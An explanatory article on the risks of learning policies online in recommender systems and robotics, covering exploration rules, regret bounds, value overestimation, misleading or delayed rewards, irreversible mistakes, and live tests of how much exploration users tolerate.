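# Safety and cost risks of learning a policy online in recommender systems and robotics

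## What it means to learn a policy online

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make decisions from the results of its earlier ones. It acts, receives a number that scores what followed, and adjusts its behavior to make high scores more likely. Nobody has to specify the right action in advance, so the method suits problems where that is hard to do, such as picking the next video for a viewer or fitting a tight plug into a socket. The system's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes. A system learns its policy online when it keeps changing that rule based on the results of its own actions while it is in use.

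A bad action in a simulator wastes only computing time, whereas one taken online affects a real person or machine. Recommender systems and robots learn by nearly the same procedure, but their errors have different consequences. A recommender's errors are spread over many people, each of whom loses a few seconds. A robot makes far fewer errors, but a single one can break a machine or end the experiment.

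### Two examples and one loop

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean et al., 2022) describes a hypothetical app that starts a video as soon as a user opens it and plays another when the video ends or the user swipes to skip it. The action is the choice of the next video. The state is what the app knows when it chooses, mainly which videos this user has watched and skipped. The reward is a number that the designers assign to the result, most naturally watch time. A hand-written policy might show recent videos on whatever topic the user most often watches to the end, but it would never find a topic that the user would like and has not yet seen. A reinforcement learning algorithm recommends videos, records how long people watch them, and uses those records to adjust the policy.

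The robot example comes from a real experiment. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to insert a plug from about 15 centimeters away. The state consists of images from two wrist cameras and the arm's readings of its own position, speed and forces. An action is a small shift and rotation of the gripper. Each attempt ends on success or after 300 steps, and the only reward is a person's yes-or-no mark for success. After eight minutes of training, guided by one recorded demonstration and automatic corrections, the arm succeeded in all 50 test attempts. The plug and socket started in the same place every time, which made the task easier.

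Designers have a lot of freedom in choosing the reward. For a music feed, *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) gives one point for a "like" plus a tenth of the fraction of the track that the user played. In robotics, *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) gives 10 points for finishing the task and subtracts 0.05 at all other steps, so finishing later earns less. *SHaRe-RL* (2025), which works with industrial connectors, compares a reward given only for success with one that rises at every step as the connector nears its target height. Training pushes the policy toward whatever the formula rewards, even where that differs from what the designers intended. For example, they may want users to enjoy what they watch but reward watch time because it is easier to measure.

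Rewards often arrive late. Lining up the plug above the socket earns nothing at the time, though the insertion depends on it. Most algorithms therefore learn a value estimate, a prediction of the total future reward that follows from a state or an action. The total usually discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Liu and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.97. With a reward of 1 at the end, a 99-step insertion is worth about 0.05 at its start, and a 54-step insertion is worth about 0.20. Training therefore favors the quicker path. In one test, they trained on a deliberately poor demonstration of 99 steps, and the resulting policy needed 54.

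*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial on the field, describes the loop that all standard algorithms share. The system observes the state, selects an action, observes the reward and the next state, and uses that record to update its policy. Suppose the gripper is just above the socket and slightly to the left. The policy moves it right and down, the plug catches on the rim, and the reward is 0. Suppose also that the learner had estimated the value of that move at 0.40, and estimates the value of the jammed position at 0.10. The result suggests that the move was worth 0 + 0.97 × 0.10, or about 0.10. A learner that updates in small steps might move its estimate a tenth of the way toward that figure, from 0.40 to 0.37. The updated policy is slightly less likely to make the same move from the same position, and it selects the next action.

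The video app goes through the same loop when a user skips a clip after two seconds. In both cases, the update changes the policy's behavior and also the data that will arrive next, because a different policy reaches different states. On-policy data is experience produced by the policy currently in training. It becomes outdated as the policy changes, which is one reason online learning keeps needing more of it.

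### One choice or a chain of choices

The simplest mathematical model of such a problem is the contextual bandit. The system sees a context, makes one choice and collects one reward, and its choice does not affect which context comes next. In *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) built a contextual bandit for the home feed of Pinterest, the image-sharing site. An existing model predicts how users will respond to each image, and the learned policy only sets the weights of two of those predictions in the ranking. Each weight has seven possible values, so the policy has 49 actions. Zhou and colleagues assume that a choice affects only the current request and set γ to 0, so the value of an action is its expected immediate reward.

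A Markov decision process drops that assumption. It consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor, a distribution of starting states, and the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that the current state holds everything needed to predict the next one. A bandit is a Markov decision process that lasts one step. Plug insertion needs the full model because every movement determines where the next one starts.

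The video feed can be modeled as a bandit problem or as a Markov decision process, and the choice affects which recommendations the system learns to prefer. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (Theocharous, Chandak and colleagues, 2020) points out that bandit methods treat every visit as if it came from a new user. Suppose an advertiser shows 100 visitors an immediate discount, 20 of them click, and nobody returns. With a slower sequence of offers, each of the 100 visitors makes five visits, and the offers earn 50 clicks in total. Clicks per visit fall from 20% to 10%, but clicks per visitor more than double. A bandit trained on immediate clicks would still prefer the discount. *RecoMind* (2025) instead models a feed as a Markov decision process in which an episode lasts until the user leaves the platform.

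The bandit model still has safety advantages. Gilbert and colleagues note that an algorithm with no model of how its choices change people cannot plan to manipulate them over time. A mistake during learning also loses only one reward in a bandit, whereas in a Markov decision process a bad first clip can lose the rest of the session.

### Online, offline and in batches

Online learning updates a policy while its experience is still coming in. Offline learning trains a policy only on data recorded beforehand, and the policy does not act until training is over. In iterated batch learning, engineers deploy a fixed policy, collect a batch of its experience, retrain it, and repeat.

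Online and offline learning differ by degree, and *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization* (Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues, 2020) proposed measuring the degree by counting how many distinct policies a method deploys to collect its data. A method that deploys *I* policies and gathers *B* records with each uses *I* × *B* records in total, but *I* is the number of times somebody has to deploy an untried policy. Offline learning has an *I* of 1. Soft actor-critic, a popular online algorithm, needs between 100,000 and a million deployments on standard simulated tasks because it changes the policy after every record. The paper's own method learned successful policies on four simulated robots with 5 to 10 deployments of 100,000 or 200,000 records each. It needed far more records than soft actor-critic to do as well, so it reduced deployments by using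 more data.

Physical robots fall at several points on this scale. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, improved a vision-language-action model, a large model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. For folding T-shirts, they ran two rounds of 300 attempts each, split among four robots, and retrained the model between rounds. They say they chose batches for convenience and regard a fully online version as a promising next step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, came closer to that. Their 16 two-armed robots sent data to a shared policy that kept training during deployment, but the robots received new copies of the policy only periodically.

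Learning in batches is also common in recommendation. *MBCAL* (2019) calls online updating "typically not achievable" in realistic recommender systems and alternates between collecting data with a frozen policy and retraining it. In *Iterative Batch Reinforcement Learning via Safe Diversified Model-based Policy Search*, Najib, Depeweg and Swazinna (2024) expect the same cycle to repeat throughout the life of an industrial control system.

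An off-policy algorithm can learn from records that other policies produced, but it may still act and learn online, so "off-policy" does not mean "offline." "Batch reinforcement learning" can mean either learning from one fixed dataset or repeating a cycle of collecting data and learning from it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) avoids the phrase because of this ambiguity.

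### Frequent retraining without reinforcement learning

In research on recommender systems, "online learning" usually covers any model that engineers update continually from a stream of new interactions, as it does in the literature that *Experience-Driven Online Learning for Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) reviews. Most of this updating is supervised learning, in which the model learns to predict what users will do and its predictions are compared with what they did. The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026), for instance, describes a recommender that trains every day on that day's user logs. Daily updates do not make it a reinforcement learner. A reinforcement learner learns from how much reward its actions bring, and it may explore, which means choosing an action partly to find out how much reward it brings.

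The distinction matters because logs contain no responses to clips that nobody saw. *An MDP-based Recommender System* (2013) notes that without exploration, a system cannot correct its estimate for an item that it wrongly ranks low. According to the paper, site operators were unlikely to allow much exploration. Supervised retraining is also subject to feedback, since its training data come from users who were responding to the system's earlier recommendations.

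Some systems learn only partly online. *TAGR* (2026) describes an advertising system at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou that trains continually on live user feedback, but also samples candidate ads from its current policy and scores them with a learned reward model. Matveev and colleagues object to calling comparable systems reinforcement learning for long-term reward, because training achieves only agreement with the reward model. Using a reward model exposes users to less experimentation, but any error in the model passes into the policy.

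A similar confusion arises in robotics. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports that 96 robots pooled their experience and raised their success rate at packaging phones from 79.2% to 98.3%. The policy learned by imitating successful runs, and failed runs were used only to identify which parts of the successful ones to practice more. This is supervised learning on data the robots generated themselves, but they still had to fail on real hardware to produce that data.

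### Regret

The standard measure of what learning costs is regret, the reward lost by a learner compared with always taking the best action. Over *T* choices it is

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \mathbb{E}[r \mid s_t, a_t^{\star}] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid s_t, a_t] \right)$$

where $a_t$ is the action that the learner took in state $s_t$ and $a_t^{\star}$ is the best action available there. If viewers finish one clip 60% of the time and another 50% of the time, a learner that shows the worse clip to 1,000 people has a regret of 100 finished views. In a Markov decision process the comparison has to cover whole episodes, so each term becomes the value of the best policy from the starting state minus the value of the policy in use. *Multi-User Contextual Cascading Bandits for Personalized Recommendation* (2025) takes the minimizing of regret as its goal for a recommender. How quickly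 regret grows depends on the exploration rule.

Regret has two weaknesses as a measure of harm. Nobody running a live system knows the best action, so researchers mostly calculate regret in theory or in simulation. Regret also reflects only what the reward measures. Under the yes-or-no reward in the plug experiment, an attempt that times out harmlessly and an attempt that cracks the socket both score 0, so they add the same regret.

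### The two risks, and three meanings of "unsafe"

*Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) states the two main objections to online learning in recommenders. An online policy may often choose poor actions early in training, and frequent updates are often too expensive.

The risk of bad actions should shrink as the policy improves, but the expense does not shrink in the same way, because new clips appear, tastes shift and grippers wear. As long as the system keeps learning, it needs new experience, computing and, on robots, people. Amin and colleagues still relied on humans to judge attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene. Each new policy also needs a check before release. Matsushima and colleagues consider this unavoidable because safety methods often lose their guarantees in practice when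 combined with neural networks. The two risks are connected, since any update can bring back bad behavior long after launch. Updating less often saves money but leaves a mediocre policy in place for longer.

In work on recommenders, "unsafe" generally means that reward falls below that of a baseline policy, an existing policy whose performance is known and accepted. Theocharous and colleagues put it as a rule never to deploy a policy that earns less per user over time than the previous one. Kiyohara and colleagues write the requirement as a probability:

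$$\Pr(V(\pi) > C) \geq 1 - \delta$$

Here $V(\pi)$ is the average reward of the new policy, $C$ is the threshold and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. In the first experiment, the threshold was 95% of the existing policy's reward. Because the requirement is on an average, a policy can meet it while serving some users much worse than before.

Roboticists more often mean that the system has broken a limit, for example on force, speed or position. The plug task allowed sideways movement of up to three centimeters in either direction from the starting point. Such a limit can apply to every movement, in which case staying within it on average is not enough.

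The third meaning is irreversible damage, such as a collision that wrecks the arm. Engineers can respond to a drop below the baseline by restoring the old policy, but that does not repair the arm. Recommenders also carry some of this risk, because a user who deletes the app after a run of bad clips will not see later improvements.

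## Why a policy acts badly while it is still learning

A learning policy has to try actions with no recorded results, and some turn out badly. This is the best-known cause of early losses, but there are four others. In a long task, random exploration may never produce a success to learn from. Errors in the value estimates lead the policy to choose actions it overrates. Rewards may come late or measure the wrong thing. Some mistakes leave the policy no chance to try again.

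### Rules for exploring

The simplest policy tracks the average reward of each action and always takes the action with the highest average, so it never explores on purpose. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) shows how this "greedy" rule fails. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 1 three-quarters of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 0.75. The learner tries each once. A quarter of the time, the better action gives 0 on that single try, and the greedy rule never takes it again. From then on, the learner gets 0.25 less reward per round, on average, than the better action would give.

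Epsilon-greedy adds random trials. With a small probability ε the system picks any action at random, and otherwise it follows the greedy rule:

$$a_t = \begin{cases} \text{a random action} & \text{with probability } \varepsilon \\ \arg\max_a \hat{\mu}_a & \text{with probability } 1-\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_a$ is the average reward from action $a$ so far. *Where to Explore* (Chen and Hegde, 2025), a paper from a TV streaming platform, gives 5% as a common value of ε in recommenders. The rule works with any ranking model, but its random trials are as likely to pick an action that has already failed a thousand times as a new one. If ε stays constant, these trials keep losing the same expected reward per round, so the best guarantee in *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) is regret that grows in proportion to time. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic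 Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) describes a schedule for reducing ε that makes regret grow only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The designer must already know roughly the gap in average reward between the best and second-best actions, and performance deteriorates quickly if that estimate is poor.

The upper confidence bound rule (UCB) directs trials toward actions with little data. It adds a bonus to each average and takes the action with the highest total:

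$$a_t = \arg\max_a \left( \hat{\mu}_a + \sqrt{\frac{C}{n_a}} \right)$$

In the version that *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) uses, $n_a$ is the number of times the system has tried action $a$, and $C$ grows with the logarithm of the total number of rounds. Suppose users have clicked clip A on 5% of 10,000 showings and clip B on 3% of 100 showings, and $C$ is 10. Clip A scores 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08 and clip B scores 0.03 + 0.32 = 0.35, so the system shows B. If B's click rate stays at 3%, the system keeps showing B until it has had about 3,750 showings, when its bonus is small enough that A scores higher. Treating each action as if it were as good as the evidence still allows is called optimism in the face of uncertainty. Either the action is good, or trying it reduces the uncertainty about it, so the system does not keep choosing a bad action.

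Thompson sampling uses chance instead of a bonus. The system keeps a probability distribution for the true average reward of each action, draws one value from each distribution, and takes the action with the highest draw:

$$\theta_a \sim P(\mu_a \mid \text{data so far}), \qquad a_t = \arg\max_a \theta_a$$

If every click rate is assumed equally likely at the start, clip B gets the higher draw about one time in four, and less often as its poor results accumulate. UCB explores B much more because its standard bonus allows for any reward between 0 and 1, while clicks at a rate of a few percent vary far less than such rewards can. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi describe versions of UCB that account for this smaller variation.

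Both UCB and Thompson sampling need a measure of uncertainty. For two clips, it is enough to count how often each has been shown. A modern recommender predicts clicks with a large neural network, which usually produces a score without a margin of error. Chen and Hegde regard this as an obstacle to using either rule, and add that Thompson sampling makes it hard for operators to control how much the system explores.

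### The least that learning can cost

A lower bound on regret is an amount that no algorithm can avoid losing. Ren and Zhang (2024), in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits*, trace the first one to a 1985 paper by the statisticians Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins, which also introduced the idea of the upper confidence bound. For rewards that are either 0 or 1, such as clicks, Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi state the bound as

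$$\liminf_{T \to \infty} \frac{\text{Regret}(T)}{\ln T} \;\geq\; \sum_{a:\,\Delta_a > 0} \frac{\Delta_a}{\mathrm{kl}(\mu_a, \mu^{\star})}$$

where $\Delta_a$ is the difference between the best action's average reward $\mu^{\star}$ and the average $\mu_a$ of action $a$. The term kl is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how easily data can tell two click rates apart. An action that is nearly as good as the best costs little per trial, but ruling it out takes so many trials that it costs more in total than a plainly bad one. The bound applies only to algorithms that eventually do well on every problem. A rule that always shows clip 7 has no regret where clip 7 happens to be best. An algorithm that also has to succeed where clip 8 is best must keep trying clip 8 often enough to tell the two cases apart.

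Another bound fixes the number of rounds and considers the hardest problem of that length. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning*, set out a proof that for any algorithm there is a problem with $K$ actions on which its expected regret over $T$ rounds is at least

$$\frac{1}{24}\sqrt{KT}$$

If $K$ actions share $T$ rounds, at least one of them gets no more than $T/K$ trials. An average over $n$ trials is accurate only to about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is $\sqrt{K/T}$ for $T/K$ trials. If one action is better than the rest by that amount, the learner cannot reliably find it. Losing $\sqrt{K/T}$ in each of $T$ rounds adds up to $\sqrt{KT}$.

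With 20 actions and a million rounds, $\sqrt{KT}$ is about 4,500, and the proven minimum is about 186. The average loss per round, $\sqrt{K/T}$, falls from about 4.5% of the maximum reward over 10,000 rounds to 0.45% over a million. The square-root lower bound is compatible with regret eventually slowing to logarithmic growth on any one problem, because for every $T$ some problem has reward gaps too small to resolve in $T$ rounds. UCB and Thompson sampling both come within a logarithmic factor of $\sqrt{KT}$, which leaves little room for improvement in the worst case.

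### Testing twenty new items

A small example puts a price on exploration. A recommender has been showing an item that users click 5% of the time, and 20 new items arrive. Users would click 19 of them 4% of the time and the other one 6% of the time, but the operator does not know this. To find out how many showings each item needs, the operator can use a common rule of thumb that Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) give for comparing two options. For a click rate $p$ it becomes

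$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\text{gap}^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.05 \times 0.95}{0.02^2} = 1{,}900$$

The rule accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference where there is none, and a 20% chance of missing a real one.

Testing all 20 items takes 38,000 showings. Compared with the current item, each of the 19 weak items loses 19 clicks and the 6% item gains 19, so the test loses a net 342 clicks. From then on, the 6% item gets one extra click per 100 showings, and the operator recovers the loss after another 34,200 showings. That may take only minutes on a large site, but on a small site the item may be out of date before then.

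The example leaves out several complications:

- The gap of two points separates the new items from each other. The winner leads the current item by only one point. Even if the operator already knows the current item's rate precisely, confirming that lead takes about 3,800 showings per item, which doubles the net loss to 684 clicks.
- The 6% item comes out on top in about 97% of tests with 1,900 showings each. In the rest, the operator picks a 4% item and goes on losing clicks.
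- There might be no good item among the 20. The test would then lose 380 clicks and earn nothing back.
- Click rates are the same for every user and never change, and a bad recommendation has no effect on later visits.
- Every item gets the same number of showings. An adaptive rule would drop the worst ones sooner.

The test loses 342 clicks compared with showing the current item, but its regret is 722 clicks because regret is measured against the best item. An operator who never tests also has regret, since the 5% item gets one fewer click per 100 showings than the 6% item for as long as it stays in place. For this problem, the Lai–Robbins formula gives a long-run minimum regret of about 106 × ln *T*, or roughly 240 more lost clicks for every tenfold increase in showings.

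### Tasks with many steps

Every showing in the 20-item test produces some information, but thousands of attempts at a task with many steps may produce almost none. Foster and Rakhlin use the example of a combination lock. At each step the learner has two choices, one that leads to the next step and one that ends the attempt. The only reward comes after the last correct choice. With 20 steps, a random attempt succeeds once in 2²⁰ tries, or about once in a million. At 10 seconds per attempt, a robot would need about 121 days of continuous work, on average, to succeed once. Until then every attempt scores 0, so a greedy rule has no basis for choosing one action over another. Foster and Rakhlin call the performance of epsilon-greedy on such tasks "disastrous rather than merely suboptimal."

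The expected time depends heavily on the length and difficulty of the task. It falls to under three hours with 10 steps instead of 20, and to about 53 minutes with 20 steps and a 75% chance of guessing each one correctly. Mistakes are usually easier to recover from in real tasks than in the lock. For example, a gripper that drifts slightly to the left can often still recover.

A learner can solve the lock in at most 21 attempts, which take three and a half minutes, if it records where each attempt ended and prefers choices it has not yet tried. Every failure then rules out one wrong choice. For the more general case in which chance affects what happens next, Foster and Rakhlin prove that an algorithm that adds UCB-style bonuses to its value estimates has regret that grows only polynomially with the number of states, actions and steps.

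However, this method works only if the learner can tell when it has returned to the same state. A robot that sees through cameras almost never receives exactly the same image twice, so it cannot simply count visits. For long tasks, Foster and Rakhlin consider it unclear how much deliberate exploration helps in practice. Engineers often avoid the problem by showing the robot a solution, as Liu and colleagues did with a single recorded demonstration of the plug insertion.

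### Overrated actions

Even with plenty of data, a policy can prefer the wrong action because choosing the highest value estimate favors actions whose values are overestimated. This happens even when no single estimate is biased. Suppose ten actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. The highest estimate will be too high 1,023 times out of 1,024, and on average it will exceed the true value by about 1.5 standard deviations.

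James Smith and Robert Winkler described this effect in decision analysis in 2006 and named it the optimizer's curse. *Optimizer's curse* quotes their illustration, in which the best-looking of three equal options is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives a figure of about two standard deviations for 30 options. The effect could easily mislead the operator in the 20-item example. If users clicked all 20 new items 4% of the time and each had only 500 showings, the best-looking one would show a click rate of about 5.6% on average. It would appear to beat the current item, which is actually better.

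In tasks with several steps, the error also spreads. Q-learning, one of the most widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, updates the value estimate $Q$ of an action toward

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ ranges over the actions available there. Suppose the robot's gripper reaches a position from which ten moves are equally good, each with a true value of 0.40, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.10. The highest estimate is about 0.55 on average. With a γ of 0.97, the learner updates the previous move toward about 0.54 instead of the correct 0.39, and the next update can carry that error another step back.

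In practice, value estimates are too high by different amounts in different states, as van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, so the policy heads for states that only look valuable. If every estimate were too high by the same amount, the policy would not change. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, on Atari video games, and its value estimates consistently ended up well above the rewards that the learned policies earned. In two games with extreme overestimation, scores dropped when the overestimation began.

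Overestimation resembles the optimism of UCB but guides exploration differently. A UCB bonus is large only where data are scarce, and it shrinks with every trial. Overestimation arises from the updates themselves and can affect actions that do not need more testing. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (2021) concludes that it makes epsilon-greedy exploration worse and slows learning, because the actions chosen as greedy are those with the largest errors. A system that learns online can correct an overestimate by taking the action and seeing a poor result, but each correction requires a bad action, and another overrated action may then replace it.

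Van Hasselt and colleagues reduced this overestimation with Double DQN, which uses one set of estimates to choose the best action and another to judge its value. If the first set overestimates an action by chance, the second is unlikely to overestimate it as much. Double DQN estimated values more accurately than DQN, learned more stably and scored higher on several games.

Double Q-learning can overcorrect ordinary Q-learning's tendency to overestimate the value of actions. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on problems with between 20 and 80 actions, all with a true value of zero. After 10,000 updates, ordinary Q-learning's estimates were too high and double Q-learning's were too low, and both errors grew with the number of actions. Li and colleagues mention recommender systems as a likely case of this, since they choose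 among so many items. In their own method, one set of estimates makes a shortlist of actions and the other picks from it. A shortlist of one action reproduces double Q-learning, and a shortlist of all actions brings back the upward bias. Some length in between should cancel the error, but the designer has to find it.

### Rewards that arrive late or measure the wrong thing

So far, each reward has been correct and has arrived in time to be useful. Suppose instead that the operator of the 20-item test cares whether users return within a week. At 1,000 showings an hour, the test would end after 38 hours, more than five days before the first complete result. UCB and Thompson sampling save clicks by dropping weak items early, which they can't do without results.

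Late rewards also slow down learning within a single robot task. If a learner keeps a table of value estimates and updates each one once, in order, as it acts, the first successful insertion changes only the estimate for the final move. Each further success along the same path reaches one move earlier, so in an insertion of 99 moves, the estimate for the first move would not change until the 99th success. Most modern systems store past experience and train on it repeatedly, which speeds this up considerably.

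Many recommenders avoid the delay by training on immediate responses such as clicks, viewing time and purchases, as Su, Wang and colleagues note in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2024). These responses are a proxy for what the operator wants, and more data cannot correct the difference between the two. If misleading thumbnails attract clicks, a policy that learns efficiently from clicks will start recommending items with such thumbnails sooner.

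Judging exploration by its immediate rewards also makes it look worse than it is. When a recommender shows an unfamiliar video, the platform may lose some viewing time that day. The benefit comes later, if the video turns out to be good and the system shows it to other people. Su and colleagues, who worked on a short-video platform with billions of users, explain that an ordinary A/B test misses most of this benefit because it divides only the users. Both groups draw on the same collection of videos, so discoveries made in one group also help the other. The researchers therefore divided the videos too. After three months, the group with exploration had about 50% more videos that had become widely popular.

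### Mistakes that cannot be made up for

Regret adds up losses, so later success can outweigh an early mistake. Liaw and Plaut (2025) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that nearly all the theory assumes such recovery is possible. Bandit analyses usually assume a limit on how bad a single reward can be. Analyses of longer tasks usually assume that the environment resets after each episode or that the learner can get from any state to any other, and neither is true for a robot that has broken its arm.

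*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) defines a trap as a state that, once reached, makes regret grow in proportion to time however well the learner acts afterward. Without outside knowledge, no algorithm can guarantee that it will avoid traps. For example, one environment may have a safe button and a button that leads into a trap, while a second environment has them reversed. Before pressing either button, the learner has no evidence about which environment it is in, so any rule that picks the safe button in one environment picks the trap in the other. Most methods with theoretical guarantees therefore assume that no mistake is fatal, or accept many fatal mistakes during training.

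Liaw and Plaut study a learner that already has a policy that works in familiar situations. In each round, it sees a new situation and either follows that policy or abstains for a reward of 0. The reward for acting is at most 1, but it can be arbitrarily negative. It changes gradually as situations become less familiar. A learner that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret, because the first situation may be extremely unfamiliar.

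Caution cannot solve every case either. If every situation is far from the familiar ones, acting might earn 1 every time or bring a huge loss on the first try. The learner gets no information by abstaining, so it must either risk the loss or give up the possible gains. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted region around the familiar situations, and stops acting where results have shown harm. If situations keep coming from the same distribution, the algorithm's average regret per round falls toward zero. But this guarantee weakens exponentially as the number of input dimensions grows, so it is of little use for a robot that works from camera images.

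Another approach is to let the learner ask a person for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that a learner can reach low regret even when some mistakes are irreversible, if it can ask a mentor what to do in unfamiliar situations. The share of rounds in which it needs help falls toward zero. Liaw and Plaut object that a mentor may be unavailable, or too expensive when there are many systems to supervise.

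A low average risk is not enough when harm is irreversible. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) distinguishes the average chance of catastrophe from the total chance. Suppose a robot's chance of breaking is 1/2 on its first attempt, 1/3 on its second, 1/4 on its third, and so on. The average risk over 1,000 attempts is only about 0.65% per attempt and still falling, but the robot's chance of surviving all of them is 1 in 1,001.

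A recommender that permanently loses one user can still learn from the others, so the usual theory fits a large population of users better than it fits one expensive machine.

### How much better algorithms can help

Better exploration rules remove much of the early loss. With 20 actions and a million rounds, the standard upper bound on the loss for a well-tuned epsilon-greedy rule is on the order of $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, or about 27,000. For UCB, it is about 4,500. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms, so the sixfold difference is only a rough guide. Su and colleagues doubt that such guarantees carry over to commercial recommenders, where feedback is noisy and late and nobody can test the modeling assumptions.

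A learner needs information from outside its own trials to go below the lower bounds. If it knows that two clips are similar, for instance, it can learn about both by showing one. An expert can also rule out actions in advance. *Constraint Sampling Reinforcement Learning*, by Mu, Theocharous and colleagues, gives the example of requiring variety among the last few recommendations. Such a restriction leaves fewer actions to test, but a badly chosen one can exclude the best policy. Their algorithm therefore trains one learner under each of several candidate restrictions and uses UCB to choose between the learners. It found good policies faster than the alternatives in four simulated environments, including a movie recommender, but it still has to use some episodes to identify the bad restrictions. Recorded data are another source of information, though a policy trained on them can get worse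 when it first starts learning online.

A better exploration rule does not fix a misleading reward, and it can make irreversible mistakes more likely. UCB gives its largest bonus to the actions with the fewest trials. In a video feed, these are usually new clips, but on a robot they can be forces or positions that the engineers never tried, for good reason.

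## What early mistakes cost users and machines

Live tests on recommender systems have found little short-term harm from exploration. However, operators screen out the worst untested items and show the rest where few people look, so these tests measure only the harm from cautious exploration. For robots, most of the evidence is accounts of individual breakages and collisions, and very few include enough information to calculate how often these happen.

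### Random titles on a home page

Chen and Hegde tested exploration on a TV streaming platform with more than 100 million monthly users. To limit the damage from showing unfamiliar titles, they chose a position on the home page that users scroll to in about 10% of sessions and that brings in about 1% of the page's engagement. One group of users saw a row of random titles there, named "Something Completely Different." A second group saw random titles at random positions in the personalized "Recommended for You" row, in numbers that would also put about 1% of engagement at risk. A control group saw no random titles.

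Engagement rose by 0.28% with the separate row (p = 0.062) and fell by 0.13% with the inserted titles (p = 0.431). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the change had no effect. Researchers usually want it below 0.05, and neither result meets that standard. Chen and Hegde think the pattern suggests that users accept strange titles more easily in a row of their own.

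A result that is not significant does not rule out a loss. If the errors are roughly normal, a p-value of 0.431 means the true effect of the inserted titles probably lies between −0.45% and +0.19%. Those positions normally bring in only about 1% of engagement, so a loss at the lower end would be nearly half of their contribution. Chen and Hegde had also filtered the pool of random titles for quality. The test therefore provides little evidence about random picks from the full catalog, or about random titles at the top of the page.

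In return, the platform got data that depended less on its own past recommendations. For the 500 most popular programs, the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.494 in the home page data as a whole and 0.203 in the data from random recommendations. When Chen and Hegde used the new data to help choose candidate titles, engagement rose significantly in a separate live test.

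### How much exploration people tolerate

Schnabel, Bennett and colleagues (2018), in *Short-Term Satisfaction and Long-Term Coverage*, varied the amount of exploration to see when people would object. Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn* describes the set-up, in which more than 600 people used a made-up movie service to find a film they would like to watch. As they added films to a shortlist, a panel recommended five films based on it. Six versions of the panel gave between zero and five of these slots to random films. Real systems explore more selectively, but the researchers wanted to find out how much harm exploration could do at worst.

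With one or two random films in the panel, participants reported no significant loss of relevance, helpfulness or transparency. With more, their ratings fell at a fairly sharp threshold. Clicks and additions to the shortlist followed the same pattern. Because the system learns from clicks, exploring beyond that threshold gives people worse recommendations and also means the system learns less from each one.

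Two slots out of five is 40%, far more than the 5% of random choices common in recommenders. But the figure does not apply to an app that plays one clip at a time. Participants could ignore a bad film because several good ones were next to it, whereas someone using the app has to sit through a bad clip or skip it. Participants also made only one choice on an imaginary service, so the study could not show whether a poor panel would have kept them from coming back.

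### Avoiding the worst matches

Some of the loss comes from showing new items to the wrong people. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, tested a remedy on live traffic at a large short-video platform. Recommenders normally look for the best item for a given user. The researchers, who work at Google, added a filter that also considers whether the user is a suitable audience for the item. It drops a new video from a user's candidates when

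$$p < \mu - 2\sigma$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that this user will be satisfied, $\mu$ is the estimated share of all viewers the video satisfies, and $\sigma$ is the uncertainty of that estimate. Suppose a video has satisfied 30 of its first 100 viewers. If every satisfaction rate was equally likely at the start, the cutoff is about 21%, so the system can still show the video to a user with a predicted probability of 25%. Once the video has satisfied 300 of 1,000 viewers, the uncertainty is smaller and the cutoff rises to about 27%, so the system can no longer show the video to that user.

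The filter cut exploratory showings by 20%, yet the number of videos that the main recommender could use grew by 10%. Two measures of user satisfaction rose by 50% and 40%. Part of that gain follows from the design, since removing the showings predicted to do worst raises the average. The growth in usable videos is more informative, because discarding showings would normally reduce that number. The baseline was Google's existing exploration system, not a feed that never explores, so the results show that some of the earlier harm was unnecessary but not how much harm remained.

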